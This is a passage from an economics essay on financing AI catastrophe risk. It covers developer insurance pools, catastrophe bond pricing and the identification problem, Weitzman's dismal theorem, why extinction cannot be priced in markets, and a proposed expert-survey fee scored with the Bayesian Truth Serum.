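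Share prices could also fall without a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues note projections that technology companies will spend $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, more than the entire Apollo programme cost after adjusting for inflation, and that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the Federal Reserve have all named the boom as a risk to growth. If the boom ended for purely commercial reasons, OpenAI might no longer be able to raise $10 billion for a pool, and Anthropic might have spent its cash on computers it could not fully use. The pool's stated size would stay the same, and any shortfall would appear only when members were asked to pay. Reactor owners' finances are checked yearly. An AI pool would need to check its members' finances more often, and to demand collateral from any member whose finances were getting worse while that member could still provide it.

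### Refilling the tower after a loss

A tower that has paid for one disaster may have little left for another. In ordinary reinsurance, a buyer can often pay an extra premium to restore used-up cover, which insurers call reinstatement. The shipowners' clubs have reinstatement after most accidents, but not after large cyberattacks or pandemics, and reinsurers would have the same reason to refuse it for AI. The period just after the first disaster might be the most dangerous, because other groups can exploit the same flaw until the developer repairs it, and nobody can recall a stolen model.

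A second $100 billion loss could come a year after the first, caused by a different developer that also goes bankrupt. Its own $20 billion of collateral would still be available, but only two of the five original members could now pay. If each member owes up to $10 billion per disaster, as reactor owners owe a separate bill for each accident, the pool would supply $20 billion while those two are still paying for the first disaster. The bonds would already have paid out, so the state would pay $60 billion, three times what it would have paid with a full tower. If the members had agreed to only one bill in any seven years, the state would pay $80 billion.

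New bonds would be expensive, if investors bought them at all. If investors doubled Reti and Weil's assumed expected loss from 2% to 4% and wanted the same multiple of expected loss, the coupon would double to 20% to 28%, or $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion a year for $10 billion of cover. The multiple would probably rise too, as it did for hurricane bonds after Hurricane Ian, and some investors might refuse to cover the same cause again.

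The mutual could instead buy the replacement in advance by selling a reserve bond that pays only for a second disaster. The bond would probably never pay out, but investors would still charge for tying up their principal. At the 3.33% that Bodoff and Gan found for hurricane bonds, a $10 billion reserve would cost at least $333 million a year, a quarter to a third of the price of the main layer.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether developers could keep operating after a catastrophe had used up the layers. If their licences required full cover, the surviving companies would have to close until somebody replaced at least $60 billion of private cover. A pause might be wise while investigators worked out what had happened. But hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on these models by then, and a sudden shutdown could add to the slowdown that Trout and colleagues fear most. Alternatively,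 the state could temporarily fill the lower layers, charge the developers for it, and decide which of their systems are safe enough to leave running.

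## Whether markets can price the tail risk of AI

Reti and Weil assumed, without data, that investors in AI catastrophe bonds would lose an average of 2% of their principal a year. A bond market might produce a better estimate, because investors who lose money when they are wrong have a reason to study the risk. But a regulator would still have to infer the risk from the price, and the same price can be consistent with very different risks.

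A bond's spread equals its expected loss times its risk multiple. If an AI bond had a spread of 12%, both of these calculations would fit:

2% × 6 = 12%

6% × 2 = 12%

In the first case, investors expect to lose little on average but charge heavily for their doubts. In the second, they expect to lose three times as much and charge roughly what they charge for hurricanes. Economists call the difficulty of telling these cases apart an identification problem, and it also affects hurricane bonds. Tomunen (2021) notes that if catastrophe models underestimated losses, part of the high spreads would cover the losses the models missed instead of rewarding investors. Tomunen compared the models' predictions with actual losses and found the two very close, though with wide margins of error.

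An AI bond market would need decades to check its loss estimates against results. A bond with a 2% chance of a total loss each year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years without one, and a bond with a 6% chance has a 54% chance. Ten years without a payout would therefore favour the 2% estimate by only 1.5 to 1. Thirty years without one would favour it by only 3.5 to 1, and the models would have changed many times by then.

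### What can stand in for a loss record

Insurers and investors have priced new risks before, so a short record of losses need not prevent a market from forming. Terrorism cover almost vanished in late 2001, but most American businesses now buy it, and investors bought cyber bonds before any cyber catastrophe large enough to test them had occurred. It is less clear that these markets got the price right, because a federal programme covers insurers' largest terrorism losses and the CrowdStrike outage was too small to test the cyber bonds.

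The best argument for a market is that it can combine information that no single person has. One fund might know that a developer's security is weak, while another has studied how hospitals would cope without the developer's model. Each buys or sells on what it knows, and the price moves toward a combined estimate. The price could be especially useful for comparing developers. If two bonds had the same trigger and size, and one paid 12% while the other paid 9%, investors would probably think the first developer more dangerous, even if nobody knew the right multiple of expected loss. How much more dangerous would still be unclear, because the first developer's expected loss would be 33% higher if both bonds paid the same multiple, but 53% higher under the formula that Bodoff and Gan fitted to hurricane bonds.

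A small market would give investors little reason to gather this information. If a fund can buy $20 million of a bond that pays one percentage point more than its risk justifies, it gains $200,000 a year, which would not cover the cost of a serious study of a frontier model. Developers' staff know more, but confidentiality agreements and insider-trading rules would keep many of them from trading on what they know.

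Scenarios could supply some of the missing evidence. In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed that the government copy an exercise from the terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them and the government. The exercise began in 2016, and since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

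Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that compulsory exercises bring in far more expertise than voluntary ones. By one estimate, more than 700 insurers took part in the compulsory exercise in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in the scenario exercises at Lloyd's in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Insurers could also reuse much of the work, since a blackout, for example, costs about the same whether or not an AI system caused it.

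The exercise would estimate a disaster's cost but not its probability, and a bond's price depends on both. The Treasury tells insurers to assume an attack, and they work out what it would cost. If a $240 billion disaster has a 0.01% chance each year, its expected annual cost is $24 million; at 1%, it is $2.4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, but estimating a scenario's cost doesn't show that it is plausible. They acknowledge that AI disasters could be global and could set off one another in ways that a scenario about a few buildings does not capture.

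Safety tests could help insurers estimate the probabilities. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use the results in place of claims data. This could work well for common errors. If an AI agent made a costly mistake in 8 of 1,000 realistic trials, an insurer could estimate that a customer using it for 50,000 similar tasks a year would see about 400. Catastrophic failures would have to be far rarer than that for anybody to keep using the model. A thousand trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. If people used the model a million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still produce about one failure a day.

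### Changing systems and better-informed developers

Hurricane modellers can use storms from the 1850s because the physics has not changed. Trout and colleagues expect AI claims data to go out of date quickly, so they expect models built on past losses to always lag behind the risk. Suppose the annual chance of a large claim was 0.5%, 1% and 2% over three successive years. An insurer that averaged the three would estimate about 1.2%, but if the chance kept doubling, it would be 4% the following year. The insurer could extrapolate the trend, but it would then be relying on a forecast of AI progress.

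The developer would also know more about its plans and test results than the investors buying its bond. Imagine two developers whose bonds have expected losses of 1% and 7%. Investors cannot tell them apart, so they assume the average of 4% and charge both twice that, or 8%. The safer developer would pay eight times its expected loss and might go without cover. Investors would then know that the remaining developer was the riskier one and charge it 14%. A law requiring both to buy cover at 8% would keep the safer developer in the market but make it subsidise its competitor.

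Audits would narrow this gap, though underwriters may not yet know what to look for. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different groups, so they do not directly prove that the underwriters were wrong.

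### The surcharge for ambiguous odds

Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the odds. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked American insurance professionals to price cover for homes that would each produce a $100,000 claim if a disaster struck. In some cases, two expert advisers agreed that the probability was 1% a year. In others, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, the insurers wanted premiums 25% to 30% higher when the advisers were imprecise or disagreed.

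Much of this surcharge could come from averaging the two figures. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that gave both equal weight would expect to pay $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, or 25% more. The difference between the two unclear cases is better evidence that insurers dislike ambiguity, because both have the same average. When the advisers contradicted each other, insurers charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes than when the advisers agreed on the range, but 8.3% less for house fires. Cabantous and colleagues had predicted that insurers would take disagreement as a sign that at least one adviser was incompetent, and a shared range as a sign that the question was hard.

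AI experts disagree far more widely than the advisers in this experiment. If one expert puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, an investor who trusts both equally would estimate 5.05%. That investor would expect about 50 times the loss that the first expert expects, even if ambiguity didn't bother them. The bond's spread would then depend mostly on how seriously investors took the more worried expert.

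Other costs also raise spreads. Zhu (2007) reports that economists' proposed explanations include worry and the fixed cost of learning how the bonds work, and that spreads become more pronounced as disasters become rarer. Froot and O'Connell's *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks* examines American catastrophe reinsurance from 1970 to 1994. Prices were generally above the fair value of the risk, especially after large disasters, and reinsurers' high cost of capital seemed to be an important reason.

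### Losses that arrive with a stock market fall

Investors in AI bonds would probably lose their principal when their shares were falling too. They would charge extra for this, because a dollar is worth more to people who have just become poorer. In the standard economic model, if a disaster cuts investors' spending by a fraction d, each dollar they lose then counts as

(1 − d)^(−γ)

ordinary dollars, where γ measures their dislike of risk. If the expected loss is 2% and spending falls by 20%, an investor with γ = 4 needs a spread of about 2% × 0.8⁻⁴, or 4.9%, just to break even. The table gives the approximate spread for other cases.

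| Fall in investors' spending | Spread if γ = 2 | Spread if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 8.3% |

In the last row, bad timing alone produces a multiple of two to four. Real spreads would probably be higher, because hurricane bonds pay more than the first row implies even though hurricanes barely affect most investors' spending. Dieckmann (2011) finds spreads of two to three times expected losses and cites earlier work showing that the standard model struggles to explain them. Dieckmann attributes the spreads to investors' fear of even a modest loss if it brings them closer to the lowest standard of living they can accept.

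This premium makes the identification problem worse. Part of a 12% spread might compensate investors for the risk that the stock market would crash after an AI disaster. That part could rise because investors owned more AI shares, even if the chance of a disaster hadn't changed.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

So far the expected loss has been uncertain but finite, but for some risks it may be infinite. Suppose a $10 billion loss has a 1% chance each year, and each loss ten times larger is a tenth as likely. The $10 billion loss adds $100 million to the average yearly loss, and so does each larger one, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundredth as likely, the losses would add $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, for a total of about $111 million. Statisticians say the first kind of risk has a fat tail, and nobody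 has enough experience of trillion-dollar disasters to say which kind AI poses.

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that limited data can itself create a fat tail. Let Y be the logarithm of people's future consumption relative to today's, after any damage from the catastrophe. Suppose Y follows a bell curve, but economists must estimate the curve's width from n observations. They must then average over every possible width, including very large ones. If they start without strong assumptions about the width, the result is a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of Y, much more slowly than a bell curve's.

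The value of an extra dollar in the future is proportional to e^(−γY), which rises very steeply as people become poorer. It rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls, so the dollar's expected value is infinite, and it remains infinite with any finite number of observations. People would then give up almost everything they have today to carry one certain dollar into the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem, and avoided the infinity by limiting how much society should value its own survival. The answer then depends heavily on where one sets the limit.

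Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the assumptions were too strong. They would make society spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, and real societies accept tiny risks when preventing them costs too much. Nordhaus also worked out how fat the tail has to be. If the probability of consumption falling to a very low level c is roughly proportional to c^k, the average value of an extra dollar is infinite only when

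γ ≥ k + 1.

To estimate k, Nordhaus used the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Ten-year periods in which output per person fell by at least 15% gave k = 4.22, so the infinity would appear only if γ exceeded 5. Nordhaus considers even 4 higher than people's behaviour usually implies. But the worst collapses, in which output fell by more than 70%, gave k = 2.36 with a large margin of error. With that k, the infinity appears at γ = 3.36, below the 4 that some financial models use. The declines came mostly from wars and swings in commodity prices, so they provide little evidence about the tail of AI risk, and Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" among the events that might still fit the theorem. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was committed more to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

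The theorem is a weaker objection to catastrophe bonds than to an unlimited state backstop. A $10 billion bond layer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is finite however fat the tail is. The state bears any losses above that. Because of the same cap, the bond's price would not reflect how large those losses could be. If one developer might cause a $100 billion accident and another were equally likely to cause a $10 trillion accident, the expected loss on their bonds would be the same.

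### What an unsold bond would reveal

In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil treated an unsold bond as a warning sign. That sign is weaker if fairly safe developers would often fail to sell their bonds too. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is dangerous, and that a dangerous developer's sale would fail 90% of the time. If a safe developer's sale would fail only 10% of the time, a failed sale should raise the regulator's estimate from 30% to 79%. If investors distrust AI triggers so much that a safe developer's sale would fail 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 39%.

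The history of catastrophe bonds suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for a new market. Sales stopped for months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, although hurricanes had not become more likely. Early in the market, Bantwal and Kunreuther found in *A Cat Bond Premium Puzzle?* that catastrophe bonds paid considerably more than comparable risky company debt, despite being largely independent of financial markets. Investors also considered California wildfire too hard to model before they bought a large bond covering it in 2025.

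A successful sale would not show that a developer was safe. Investors wanted more of the World Bank's riskier pandemic bonds than it had to sell, and lost all their principal within three years. The result would be most informative if two developers offered bonds with identical terms in the same week and only one found buyers. Distrust of the trigger would affect both sales, so the difference would more likely reflect investors' views of the developers.

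### Why no contract can price extinction

Insurance against human extinction would be worthless to its buyer because nobody would be left to collect. An investor might sell it for any premium, since they would never have to pay out. The price would therefore be close to zero whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten.

Extinction risk would also drop out of an ordinary AI bond's spread, which compares the bond with a Treasury security, because extinction would make both worthless. Suppose a Treasury security and an AI bond each promise $100 in ten years and sell for $70 and $50. If investors then came to believe there was a 10% chance of extinction within the decade, and nothing else changed, the prices would fall to $63 and $45. The AI bond would still cost five-sevenths as much as the Treasury security. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi,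 2026) proves the general result that the ratio of two assets' prices depends only on futures in which money still has value, provided both assets pay at the same time.

If one developer had a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster that most people survived, and another had the same chance plus a 1% chance of causing extinction, both would pay the same spread. Reti and Weil hope the bonds would still make extinction less likely, because developers would adopt better safety standards to lower their payments. This could work for precautions that prevent both kinds of disaster, such as stopping thieves from copying a model. But a developer would not lower its payments by spending money on a danger that would become apparent only by causing extinction.

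### Looking for AI risk in interest rates and share prices

Although extinction cancels out of spreads, it might affect interest rates themselves. People who doubt that they will be alive in thirty years have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to make them much richer also have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected either outcome would push up interest rates after inflation. In a simple version of the theory,

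interest rate = impatience + chance of extinction + γ × growth − an allowance for uncertainty.

With impatience at 1%, growth at 1.5%, γ = 2 and no allowance for uncertainty, the interest rate is 4%. Either a 1% annual chance of extinction or an extra half a percentage point of growth would raise it to 5%. An investor looking only at the rate could not tell whether it rose because people expected faster growth or because they feared extinction.

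Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted in an earlier post that 30- to 50-year interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models the same link between interest rates and expectations of AI. It predicts that rates would rise well before transformative AI arrived, then reach about 35% if the economy began to grow by 30% a year.

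Andrews and Farboodi tested whether American government bond yields reacted to 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern held when the researchers left out individual releases and accounted for other economic news.

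Investors therefore seem to take AI news seriously, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' theory would suggest for faster AI progress. In the simple model, the average release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or, if growth did not change, cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, which is twice as large because γ = 2. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

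Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations for the falling yields in which investors expect more growth. AI profits might go to wealthy people who save more and buy safe bonds, or faster growth might make government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that investors have become less optimistic. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose around the releases of open models, which anybody can download, and fell around the releases of closed ones. This difference makes the evidence harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

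Share prices are similarly ambiguous. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that buys AI shares to protect itself against losing income to AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write almost all of the paper and acknowledges that one of its propositions, about blocking AI development, is wrong as stated. In the main example, there is a 1% chance each year of a sudden AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by half but cuts the household's by a quarter. AI shares then cost roughly twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. High AI share prices could therefore reflect fear of AI as well as hope for profits. A higher chance of extinction would narrow this price gap, because shareholders would not be alive to receive the larger dividends.

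### A state fee based on what experts believe

If no market can price extinction, a government could charge developers directly for the risk. Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages to smaller harms that suggest a larger, uninsurable danger. Trout objects that courts would struggle to estimate how the two are connected, and that developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their models safer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* instead proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run. Experts would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster, and a government agency would estimate the harm, perhaps with help from an exercise like Carpenter's. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion.

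Experts might not answer carefully, or honestly, if nobody could ever check their answers. Trout would therefore pay them through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The main part of the score is

score = ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ predicted share).

Suppose 100 experts say whether a disaster has at least a 1% chance of happening. For simplicity, they all predict that 25% will say yes and 75% will say no, but 40% say yes and 60% say no. Each yes scores ln(40 ÷ 25), or 0.47, and each no scores ln(60 ÷ 75), or −0.22. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people expected. A second part of the score, omitted here, rewards accurate predictions of the other answers.

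Honest answers tend to be rewarded because people infer something about others' opinions from their own. An expert who has seen alarming test results will suspect that other experts have seen them too, and so should expect "yes" to be more common than the whole group predicts, since the group includes people who have not seen the results. Someone who has seen reassuring results should expect the same of "no". Each does best by telling the truth, as long as enough other experts are honest and nobody has another reason to lie.

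Developers have another reason to lie, because a lower average estimate reduces their fees. If a developer believes the risk is 0.3% but reports zero, and its answer is one of 100 that the agency averages, the average falls by 0.003 percentage points. On a $1 trillion disaster, that would save the developer $30 million per training run. Trout suggests paying much more for high scores, or leaving each developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. The second remedy would remove the direct benefit of understating the risk, but a developer could then overstate it to raise its competitors' fees. Trout would also make independent experts the vast majority of respondents, so that everyone could expect most of the others to answer honestly.

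The rule has other weaknesses, which Trout mostly acknowledges. Experts could agree on their answers in advance, so the government would have to fine collusion and reward people who reported it. Respondents must also predict each other's answers from their own knowledge, so developers could not run a similar survey beforehand. But researchers have already published surveys of AI experts' views on extinction, and an expert could copy those figures into the predictions. Few studies have tested the rule in practice, and none of those Trout cites concerned a catastrophe.

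The agency would also have to decide how to combine honest answers that differed widely. If three experts estimated 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, the fee on a $1 trillion disaster would be $1 billion using the middle answer and about $34 billion using the average. Unlike a bond, the survey can include extinction, because it pays the experts as soon as they have all answered. But because it pays them for honesty rather than accuracy, the agency could still charge the wrong fee if most of them truthfully reported the same mistaken belief about how dangerous a model was.
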